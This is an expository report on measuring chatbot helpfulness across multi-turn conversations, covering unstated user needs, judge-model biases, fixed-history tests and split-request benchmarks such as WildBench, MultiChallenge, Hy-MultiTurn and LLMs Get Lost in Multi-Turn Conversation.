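# Measuring how helpful a chatbot is over a whole conversation, including needs the user never states

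## What helpfulness over a whole conversation means

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Evaluators usually test a chatbot by asking it a question and grading the answer. A conversation is harder to grade because the person states only part of their purpose, pursues it over a few exchanges, and may leave without achieving it. Measuring helpfulness over a conversation means estimating how far the chatbot served that purpose, including the parts the person never stated.

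In this report, a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The conversation history is everything both sides have said up to the reply being scored. An unstated need is something that would help the user but that they have not asked for in words.

### Four kinds of unstated need

Take an invented case. A woman writes that she is moving abroad at the end of the month, that her lease ends on the 28th and the van comes on the 30th, and that she would like a packing list. The chatbot writes a sensible one, room by room. She asks for a version that fits on one page, gets it, and closes the window. She made two requests and the chatbot met both. Still, it missed several things:

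- She is taking a cat. She knows this perfectly well and left it out because it didn't seem relevant to a list.
- She would rather have the list in order of packing day than room by room. The idea has never crossed her mind, but if she saw both versions she would pick at once.
- Between the 28th and the 30th her furniture has nowhere to go. Both dates are in her own message and she hasn't put them together.
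- Suppose the new country waives import duty on used household goods only for people who hand over an inventory at the border. She has never heard of such a rule, so she cannot ask about it.

An evaluator must use different evidence for each of these needs when deciding whether a chatbot deserves credit. The user knows she has a cat, so the evaluator can rely on her word or, in a made-up test, on a fact sheet the evaluator wrote beforehand. The chatbot then earns credit if it asks a clarifying question (one meant to obtain missing information before or while answering) or includes a line about pets in case she has one.

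What she says she wants is a much less reliable guide to how the list should be ordered. If someone had asked her in advance, she would probably have said she didn't mind. The evidence here is her reaction to actual alternatives, and it applies only to her. Another person may prefer the room-by-room version, so a scorer who rewards packing-day order for everybody is applying their own taste.

The two-day gap is different because anyone who reads her message closely can find it, so several readers could agree on it without meeting her. But they cannot tell from the text whether she has already dealt with it (the furniture may be going to her sister's garage), and therefore whether a warning would help her or just add clutter.

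To judge the customs inventory, the evaluator has to ask someone who knows the rules or wait to see what happens at the border. Neither her testimony nor a close reading is enough. Her opinion at the end of the chat is almost useless here, because she would thank the chatbot just as warmly for a list that left her with a tax bill.

### The hidden goal

Researchers often describe this situation with a small piece of notation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, write *z* for what the user is trying to achieve. If *u* stands for the user's messages and *a* for the chatbot's replies, the conversation history at turn *t* is

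*H*ₜ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ).

The chatbot chooses its reply *a*ₜ using only *H*ₜ. The user's next message depends on *H*ₜ, the reply, and *z*. At the end, a scorer reads the conversation, with or without access to *z*. We call *z* a hidden goal when an evaluator has written it down and kept it from the chatbot.

In their experiments, Suh and colleagues give *z* to a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and answers the chatbot. Two judge models, language models that score replies or conversations, read *z* and the complete conversation. Each gives a whole number from 0 to 10, and the average is the chatbot's score. Suh and colleagues withhold *z* from the chatbot for realism, noting that real people's requests typically start out underspecified, meaning they leave out information the chatbot needs to fulfil them well.

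A chatbot without access to *z* is not helpless. It can weigh the goals that fit the history so far, and the best reply is the one with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*z* | *H*ₜ) · *V*(*a*, *z*),

where *p*(*z* | *H*ₜ) is the probability of a goal given the history, and *V*(*a*, *z*) is the score the whole conversation can be expected to earn if the chatbot replies with *a* and the goal is *z*. Some invented numbers show what this does. Change the packing case so that the woman's first message gives no dates and mentions no van, and say it is an even bet whether she is filling a van or two suitcases. A list for a van earns 10 if she has the van and 2 if she has the suitcases, so 6 on average. Asking which it is costs one point for the extra turn and then leads to the right list, for 9 either way. Over the conversation the question wins. A grader who looks at the first reply in isolation has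 a full list on one side and no list on the other, and will quite likely mark the question down.

The first of two difficulties with the notation is that it treats *z* as settled before the first message. That fits the cat but not the order of the list, because the user forms a preference about the order only on seeing the alternatives. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on two recent research papers, makes the same point about exploratory problems, where people often discover what they want by seeing what they don't want.

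The other difficulty is obtaining *z*. Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise the user's high-level goal from records of real conversations. Such a summary can include the cat if the woman mentions it at some point, but it is very unlikely to include a customs rule that neither she nor the chatbot brought up. A chatbot that raised the inventory unprompted would be giving proactive help, which is useful help with a need the user hasn't stated. Tests such as ProactBench try to measure this directly, but a scorer that has only the summary would have no particular reason to reward it.

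### Why good replies need not add up to a helped user

Both replies in the packing conversation would pass any ordinary check against the message before them, so their average score would be good even though the furniture is still on the pavement. Scoring replies one at a time cannot detect a need the user never mentioned.

Scoring each reply separately also undervalues replies that help only later in the conversation. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* traces this to the way developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate candidate replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. The raters judge single replies, so they never see what a clarifying question would have led to, and according to the essay this makes the model too quick to answer.

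CollabLLM, a system described in one of the two papers the essay discusses, is meant to fix this by changing what is scored. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation several times. The method scores each continuation as a whole, and the average score becomes the value of the original reply. The score combines success at the task (for programming, whether the final code passes its tests) with two measures of the user's experience: a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how well the chatbot engaged the user. A reply that only asks a question can therefore get a high value if good conversations tend to follow it.

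The CollabLLM team then ran a randomised trial in which 201 people, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, wrote documents with an unnamed assistant. People who had the retrained model worked more efficiently and rated their documents and the interaction more highly than people who had the original, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model was small by current standards, and the quality ratings came from the participants themselves. The original model still did worse than the retrained one when it was instructed to ask clarifying questions, and people found it repetitive and inefficient. An evaluator therefore needs to judge whether each question was worth the user's time, not just count the questions.

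That time matters in itself, and scores for individual replies leave it out. Five replies might all score well if each competently repairs a misunderstanding left by the one before. The other paper in the essay, *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, compares the quality of the work produced at each turn with the user's effort, which it approximates by the number of turns the user leads, adjusted for how much text they have to read. In the paper's travel-planning experiment, the simulated user also grades the chatbot's progress at every turn and gives up when its patience runs out. A chatbot that would have produced an excellent itinerary on the ninth turn gets no credit if the user left on the sixth.

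### How developers define helpfulness

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models ought to behave, and both go well beyond doing what the user says. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), dated 21 January, plays a central part in training the company's Claude models. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Askell and Carlsmith list five things Claude has to pay attention to when someone gives it a task:

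- Immediate desires, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally. A person who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. A person who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
- Final goals, the motive behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
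- Background desiderata, the implicit standards that users might not mention even when spelling out their aims, such as staying in the same programming language.
- Autonomy. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
- Wellbeing, which includes the user's long-term flourishing. If someone says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

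The two-day gap and the customs inventory both fall under final goals, and the order of the list is close to a background desideratum. The bug example contains something like a scoring rule, in which a response gets credit for mentioning the further problem and doesn't have to solve it. But Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. They tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and they also list needless clarifying questions on simple tasks among the habits that make it annoying. An evaluator who takes this seriously has to penalise assuming or asking too much as well as too little, and the constitution doesn't specify how to weigh these errors against each other.

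Askell and Carlsmith also deny that helpfulness means pleasing the user. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is reasonable but hard to measure, because a survey at the end of a chat records what people think before they have reflected.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arguing that more capable models must do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. The Spec now rests on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI builds the whole approach on faithfulness, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes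 as understanding what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how earlier conversations, stored memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what a person intends.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that bears most directly on unstated needs. OpenAI tells its model to consider both what the user appears to want now and how the user might respond to relevant information, "overlooked consequences", or a chance to think again. For instance, the model can point out that a person might later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision the person has already made. By this standard, a good reply to the woman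 with the van mentions the two days but does not change the booking.

This is more a change in emphasis than in doctrine. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) discussed misread requests as a source of risk. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and one of its remedies was to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a particular problem for evaluators, because two scorers are likely to disagree on those cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

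Under OpenAI's Spec, a chatbot should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that it should not infer such a wish from what it thinks people want to hear. This rule complicates the evidence for preferences, because many people would choose a flattering answer over a straight one. That choice would reveal a preference, but the chatbot should not act on it unless they ask.

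An older tradition did treat the user's satisfaction as the thing to explain. Walker and colleagues' *PARADISE* (1997) dealt with spoken dialogue systems, the kind that let a caller look up train times by voice. The method takes users' satisfaction ratings and fits a formula to them, roughly

satisfaction ≈ α · (task success) − Σ *w*ᵢ · (cost *i*),

in which the costs cover the efficiency and the quality of the dialogue (the number of turns, say, or how often the system misheard) and the weights α and *w*ᵢ come from the data. Once fitted, the formula can score dialogues without a fresh survey. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review article, credits PARADISE with separating what the task requires from how the system behaves, and with allowing comparisons between systems that perform different tasks. The review also reports that practitioners now use it much less, because modern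 chatbots are too complex for it. Task success is easy to define for a train enquiry and hard to define for most of what people bring to a chatbot. And a formula fitted to satisfaction would have given the packing conversation an excellent score.

### The evaluator's four choices

Anyone building a test of conversational help has to decide where the user's turns come from, where the user's unstated goal comes from, who does the scoring, and what unit they score, such as a single turn or the whole conversation.

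The user's turns can come from people talking to the chatbot live, from a simulated user, or from a script. In a fixed-history test, the evaluator writes the earlier turns or takes them from a record, and the chatbot produces only the next reply. This test is cheap and repeatable, but nobody is there to answer if the chatbot asks a question. Records of past conversations also cannot show how the person would have responded to a different reply. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* gives this limit as the reason researchers keep using simulated users despite their flaws.

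The hidden goal can be invented by the evaluator, summarized from a real conversation, or held by a real person who never writes it down. The last case occurs in an arena, a public site where people talk to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The voter knows their own purpose better than any outside scorer could, except for the part that depends on things they don't know.

The scorer can be the user, an outside expert, a judge model, or, for some tasks, a program that checks the result. Outside scorers usually work from a rubric, which lists what a reply must contain or avoid to earn credit. WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that Suh and colleagues use, has a separate checklist for each conversation, averaging 11.4 items. The score is then a pass rate (the share of test items on which the reply meets the rubric) or a win rate (the share of paired comparisons in which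 scorers prefer one chatbot to another).

Rubrics and judge models can be wrong. OpenAI researchers describe on the company's alignment blog how they check the rubrics they use to grade models against the Model Spec. They write sample replies, have people label each one as compliant or not, and check whether grading with the rubric gives the same verdict. When it doesn't, they look by hand for the source of the error, which may be the rubric, the judge model's reading of it, or the human label.

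The unit scored can be a single reply, the final answer, or the whole conversation, and it depends partly on the earlier choices. A fixed-history test can score only the next reply. Scoring the final answer suits tasks that end in a product, such as code or a travel plan, but it ignores what the user went through to get there. Scoring the whole conversation covers the user's effort, the questions and, if the hidden goal includes them, unstated needs. However, it requires a person or a program to play the user to the end, and it gives developers little indication of which reply went wrong.

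## Scoring the next reply in a conversation fixed in advance

The cheapest way to test a chatbot on a conversation is a fixed-history test, which has four steps:

1. The evaluator picks a conversation from a record of real chats, writes one, or has language models write one.
2. The evaluator cuts it off after a user message, so the history ends with a request nobody has answered.
3. Each chatbot receives that same history and writes the next reply.
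4. A person, a judge model or a program scores the reply.

Nobody has to play the user, and a test with 500 histories needs only 500 replies from each chatbot. Most of the progress since 2023 has been in the fourth step, where evaluators have moved from one overall grade to criteria specific to each conversation.

### Grades from a judge model

MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), made judge models popular. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In one, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then asks for it to be rewritten with every sentence starting with the letter A. The benchmark fixes only the user's messages, so the second follows whatever the chatbot replied to the first. A judge model, mainly GPT-4, either graded each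 reply out of ten or read two chatbots' conversations and picked the better one.

To check GPT-4's judgments, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time on the first turn, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement was close to 100% when one chatbot was far better than the other, but only about 70% when they were well matched and so hardest to compare without a judge.

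Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors, including position bias, which they tested by showing each judge two very similar answers and then swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. When the verdicts differed, the judge had usually favoured whichever answer came first. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts matched.

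To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. They concluded that they had too little data to tell whether models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

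Newer judges still have these problems. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's model may not work on another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that handle images as well as text, and finds that they are more prone to length bias than to position bias and tend to score their own answers higher. An evaluator who has human labels for a sample of replies can use them to correct some of this error in the final score.

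MT-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score above 9, which leaves less than a point to separate them.

### A checklist for each conversation

A grade out of ten also doesn't show what the judge was looking for, so Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 1,024 tasks in *WildBench* its own checklist. They selected the tasks from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots, leaving out any that three language models all rated as easy. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them.

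The judge reads the history, the reply and the checklist, writes down strengths and weaknesses, and gives a grade *S* from 1 to 10. The WB-Score is the average of 2(*S* − 5), so a borderline reply, graded 5, scores zero. The published table appears to multiply this average by ten, in which case GPT-4o's score of 65.3 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

A second measure, WB-Reward, compares each reply with those of three reference models. A reply scores 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 if slightly worse and -1 if much worse. To limit length bias, the evaluator can turn a slight win into a tie when the winning reply is longer by more than a set margin. A margin of 500 characters gave the best match with people's votes.

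The checklists slightly raised the WB-Score's correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena, from 0.905 to 0.925 across the models Lin and colleagues compared. GPT-4o led their September 2024 leaderboard, which predates every current model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page now has 71 entries and still lists the test as unsaturated, meaning that scores have not clustered near the top.

For unstated needs, the content of the checklists matters more than the correlation. Lin and colleagues print a six-question checklist for a request to write an essay about the G20 summit. Five of the questions restate the user's instructions (over 1,200 words, poetic language, plenty of data, the role of young people, ancient Indian references), and the sixth is about clear structure. When language models write a checklist from a request, most of it will restate the request. For the woman moving abroad, such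 a list would probably include "fits on one page" and leave out the two days when she has nowhere to put her furniture.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, scoring each of its 273 conversations, which average five turns, with a single yes-or-no question about one likely oversight. In 113 of them, the question is whether the chatbot applies something the user mentioned earlier. For example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has nut allergies and later wants dessert recipes to make for her at home. The rest test whether the chatbot keeps following an instruction from the first turn (69), edits the right version of a document (41), or stands by its own earlier statement when the user contradicts it (50).

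The judge sees only the last reply and the question. In the dessert example, the question is whether any recipe contains nuts. MultiChallenge's convention is that "yes" means a pass, but here the passing answer is "no", so anyone writing such questions should record which answer passes. With these questions, the judge's verdicts matched those of experienced human raters 94% of the time. When it had the whole conversation and general criteria instead, they matched only 37% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that a model that would miss the allergy when answering also misses it when judging. The specific question works because a person has already noticed that the allergy matters and written the question to check for it.

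The final score is the average pass rate over the four categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.4%, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview at 37.2%. GPT-4o scored 12.5%. All three are 2024 models. The scores don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives more credit for a good question than either of these tests. It has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the maximum available. A reply can earn points for asking for missing context, such as how long a fever has lasted. But because nobody answers, the score can't show whether the patient would have understood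 the question or whether the chatbot would have used the answer well.

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. Their worst-case performance was still a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking context. These findings date from August 2025 at the latest, so they are a poor guide to today's models.

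### Longer conversations and fatal errors

The most recent results come from Hy-MultiTurn (July 2026), by Ye and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University. It has 209 tasks in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long. They identified six recurring kinds of failure from real failures of a large Chinese chatbot and wrote new conversations around them. They fixed the right answers and the scoring criteria before adding unrelated small talk, so that the small talk could not change what counted as correct.

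The six dimensions vary in difficulty. The last column shows the range of average scores across 22 model configurations, which include some models both with and without extended reasoning.

| Dimension | What the last reply has to get right | Best configuration | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | Apply a fact the user mentioned in passing | GPT-5.5 | 19.2–71.2% |
| Precise execution | Follow dozens of accumulated and revised rules | GPT-5.4 | 58.4–87.4% |
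| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest value of everything that changed | Grok 4.5 | 19.6–90.0% |
| Object localization | Pick out the right items from a complicated description | Grok 4.5 | 44.4–95.2% |
| Action suppression | Hold back while agreed conditions remain unmet | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8–64.8% |
| Reference resolution | Work out what "it" refers to many turns later | Grok 4.5 | 20.8–78.0% |

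Constraint memory is closest to the unstated needs in the packing example. In one task, the user complains about cat hair on the couch in the second turn, then asks for ten flowers for the home in the 45th, suggesting lilies and roses as examples. Lilies can kill cats. Grok 4.5 accounted for the cat and the danger of lilies but still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

Action suppression covers the opposite problem, a reply that does too much. In one example, a user at a drug company sets out the formal conditions for quarantining a batch. None of these conditions are met in the later turns, but the user, under pressure from a manager, asks for a table of quarantine actions. The right reply summarises where things stand and leaves the actions out. Extended reasoning helped least on this dimension.

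Each task has between 3 and 176 criteria with weights *w*ᵢ, and the main measure, which Ye and colleagues call importance, is

importance = (Σ *w*ᵢ over the criteria the reply meets) / (Σ *w*ᵢ over all criteria).

Constraint memory, action suppression and reference resolution also have a gate, a criterion so basic that a reply that fails it scores zero regardless of the rest. A second measure, strict accuracy, counts only replies that meet every criterion. GPT-5.5 led on both, with 77.2% importance and 41.1% strict accuracy, ahead of Grok 4.5 (75.8% and 39.9%) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (74.2% and 35.9%). GPT-5.5's lead over Grok 4.5 isn't statistically significant. So even the best model of mid-2026 gave a reply the user could accept as it was only about two times in five, on tasks the researchers chose partly for their difficulty.

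A program checks precise execution, and three judge models from different companies score everything else one criterion at a time. The judges agreed on 94% of decisions and ranked the chatbots almost identically, although Claude Opus 4.6's score differed by 8.7 points between the most and least lenient judges. Ye and colleagues found no significant self-preference. Perhaps scoring narrow criteria reduces self-preference, though this one test can't establish that. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since three models can all make the same mistake.

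### Scoring two replies to one request

In another invented case, a man having eight people to lunch on Saturday asks when to light the charcoal. He adds that his niece is coming straight from swimming, and that his sister has carried an adrenaline pen since the girl reacted to sesame last summer. The next three turns are about keeping drinks cold, a message asking guests to bring chairs, and what to do if it rains. In the fifth, he asks for five cold Middle Eastern dishes he can make on Friday night, with ingredients and quantities. The evaluator has written the first four replies in advance, and none mentions sesame.

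A checklist for the fifth reply might look like this:

- Gate: no dish contains sesame in any form, including tahini, halva and za'atar.
- There are five cold dishes (weight 1).
- He can make all of them on Friday night (1).
- Every dish has a list of ingredients (1).
- The quantities are right for eight people (1).
- The reply says that it leaves out sesame because of the niece, or warns him to check bought items such as flatbread (3).

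The first chatbot suggests hummus, baba ganoush, tabbouleh, lentil salad and stuffed vine leaves, all with ingredients and sensible quantities. Both dips contain tahini, a sesame paste. The second chatbot replaces the dips with roasted peppers and cucumber in yoghurt, explains why, and warns him about the flatbread, but omits the quantities.

| Scoring rule | Reply with tahini | Reply without sesame |
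|---|---|---|
| Share of all six criteria, equally weighted | 67% | 83% |
| One question: is the menu free of sesame? | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted criteria with a gate | 0% | 86% |
| Every criterion required | Fail | Fail |

With equal weights, a menu that could put a child in hospital gets two thirds of the marks. With the single question, a judge would fail that menu but would also pass a reply with one sesame-free dish and no recipe. The gate avoids both problems if its writer lists the forms sesame can take. If it said only "no sesame seeds", a judge might well accept the hummus.

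The last criterion is debatable, since a menu that leaves out sesame without mentioning it would be just as safe. I've given it the most weight because the man will do the shopping himself and may buy bread covered in seeds.

 A reply that wanted to know whether any guest had allergies would earn nothing for it, since he has already said so.

### Inheriting another chatbot's replies

The lunch test starts from four replies that the tested chatbot didn't write. If the chatbot had written them, it might have responded to the first message by asking whether the niece reacts to traces of sesame, and then had the answer when planning the menu. The test can't credit it for asking early or penalise it for mistakes it might have made in those replies.

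Ye and colleagues measured how much fixing the chatbot's earlier replies matters. Their main test fixes those replies in only two of its six dimensions, object localization and reference resolution. In the other four, each chatbot writes its own replies to the scripted user messages. For three of those four, they reran 17 configurations, first with a history containing GPT-5.5's replies and then with the user's messages alone.

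| Dimension | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint synthesis | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Action suppression | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

In constraint memory, the borrowed replies helped because GPT-5.5 had often turned a passing remark into an explicit rule, such as sticking to pet-safe plants. The tested chatbots therefore got credit for following rules that GPT-5.5 had stated for them. In constraint synthesis, removing the chatbot's replies altogether worked just as well, which suggests that outdated figures in the chatbots' own earlier summaries had been causing errors. A fixed history avoids that problem, but a real user would run into it.

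The borrowed replies also changed the chatbots' ranking. In constraint memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first place (78.6%) to fourth (66.3%), while DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from last place (13.8%) to 54.3% and overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures come from a single run with one judge, so the individual changes are uncertain. But the gap between the best and worst configurations shrank from 65 points to 31, and *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that borrowed histories move a chatbot's results closer to those of the model that wrote the histories.

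Fixed histories still have advantages. When two chatbots continue the same conversation, neither gets an easier user or a better start, so any difference in score comes from the last reply, chance or the judge. An evaluator can also rerun the same items a year later, or look up exactly which criterion a new version started to fail. Grading a model on all of WildBench with the WB-Score took about ten minutes and cost $5, whereas Ye and colleagues list the cost of having each chatbot write its own history as a limitation of their test. Most of the work is in building the items. Even with a machine-written draft, MultiChallenge's editors spent an average of 74 minutes on each conversation, or about 335 hours for the full set.

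The borrowed replies also matter more for some needs than for others. A fixed history can test whether a chatbot notices the two-day gap in the packing example, and ProactBench uses fixed histories to score help the user didn't ask for. But the woman never mentions the cat, so a fixed history can't test whether the chatbot would have found out about it.

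## Revealing a request piece by piece

An evaluator can take a problem with a known answer, split it into pieces, and have the user mention them one at a time. The chatbot writes all its own replies, and the evaluator can still mark the result against an answer key. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). Chatbots did far worse on it than when they received the same problems in a single message.

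### From a problem to a conversation

One example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question is how long it will take him to have 60. He loses 8 an hour, so his pile grows by 20 − 8 = 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces, which amount to this:

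1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Suppose a chatbot answers after the fourth piece. It divides 60 by 20 and gets three hours, which is correct given what the user has said so far. When the user brings up the melting, the chatbot could start again or adjust its earlier answer. To adjust it, the chatbot could calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That total is too low because snowballs also melt during those 1.2 hours. The arithmetic is correct at each step, and the chatbot gets the wrong total only because it built on its earlier answer.

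GPT-4o proposed the pieces for each problem, and two of the researchers reviewed every set. The first piece always states the overall goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. To check that splitting lost no information, Laban and colleagues gave a model all the pieces at once, both in order and shuffled. They dropped any problem where the model's score was less than 80% of its score on the original wording.

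For most tasks, the conversation then runs as follows:

1. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, sends the first piece.
2. The chatbot replies however it likes. Nobody warns it that more information is coming.
3. If the reply contains a complete answer, the system extracts and scores it. A correct answer ends the conversation.
4. Otherwise, the simulated user picks the remaining piece that fits best, rewords it and sends it. It reveals at most one piece per turn, and the conversation ends when there are none left.

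The chatbot can therefore make several attempts at each problem, which ought to help it.

Laban and colleagues compare the result with two single-message versions, the original request and a bulleted list of all the pieces. The list shows whether the rewording itself hurt performance. If a chatbot handles both versions but fails in the conversation, the cause must be the gradual delivery.

### Aptitude and unreliability

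Chatbots give different answers on different runs, so Laban and colleagues ran each problem ten times per model in each version. From the ten scores, each between 0 and 100, they calculate the average and two other measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes a near-best run, and unreliability is the gap between a near-best and a near-worst run. They calculate both for each problem and then average over problems. Here are two invented sets of ten runs on one summarising task:

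| | Scores, lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| Split request | 20, 20, 35, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 90 | 59 | 90 | 70 |

The two lowest scores in each row are equal, and so are the two highest, so the percentiles are those values. Splitting the request lowers this chatbot's average score by 29 points but its near-best score by only 5.

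These measures are much coarser on tasks scored only as pass or fail. A chatbot that solves a problem in two runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on that problem, and so does one that solves it in eight. A chatbot could go from ten successful runs to two without any change in its aptitude. Four of the six tasks in the experiment are pass-or-fail, so the conclusion that chatbots mostly lose reliability rather than ability depends partly on how Laban and colleagues define ability.

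### How much splitting costs

They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The 600 problems covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Every model did worse overall when the user split the request. The paper gives three figures for the size of the drop, and they measure different things:

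- The 39% in the abstract is a relative loss. Averaged over models and tasks, chatbots kept 61% of their score on the full request.
- The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points. The published scores don't reproduce these two averages across all 15 models.
- A caption gives 35% without defining it. This matches the loss in percentage points on the four pass-or-fail tasks, where the 15 models average about 84% on full requests and 49% on split ones.

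The 39% is the best supported of the three.

Models kept 95.1% of their score when all the pieces were listed in one message, so rewording can't explain the drop. When the pieces came one at a time, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled, with near-best and near-worst runs of the same problem about 50 points apart. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

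Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't fix the unreliability in split conversations. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on full requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in split conversations it stayed around 30. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. They could translate each new pair of sentences without redoing the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

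### Why early answers do lasting damage

Laban and colleagues identify four habits behind the drop:

- Chatbots answer too soon. In coding and maths, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns averaged 31%, against 64% when it came in the last fifth.
- They hold on to their own wrong answers, adding to them instead of starting again. Even the correct programs they wrote in split conversations were 27% longer than those they wrote for full requests.
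- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from the second and third.
- They write too much. On five of the six tasks, scores were 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest.

This evidence is correlational, and the first comparison may be partly circular. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if an answer's position is measured as a fraction of the turns that took place, a correct first answer always falls in the last fifth.

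The experiments with restating the request are stronger evidence. Laban and colleagues ran them with two models on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
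| One piece per turn, then a final message restating them all | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the chatbot needs, as in the second row. The main difference is the preceding conversation, which lowers the score by 14 to 18 points. Laban and colleagues therefore advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message.

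### Users who revise and switch goals

Real users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville added both behaviours to the test in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026). Changing a problem normally changes its answer, so someone would have to write a new answer key. Tack and colleagues avoid this by putting the original problem at the end of the conversation and working backwards from it.

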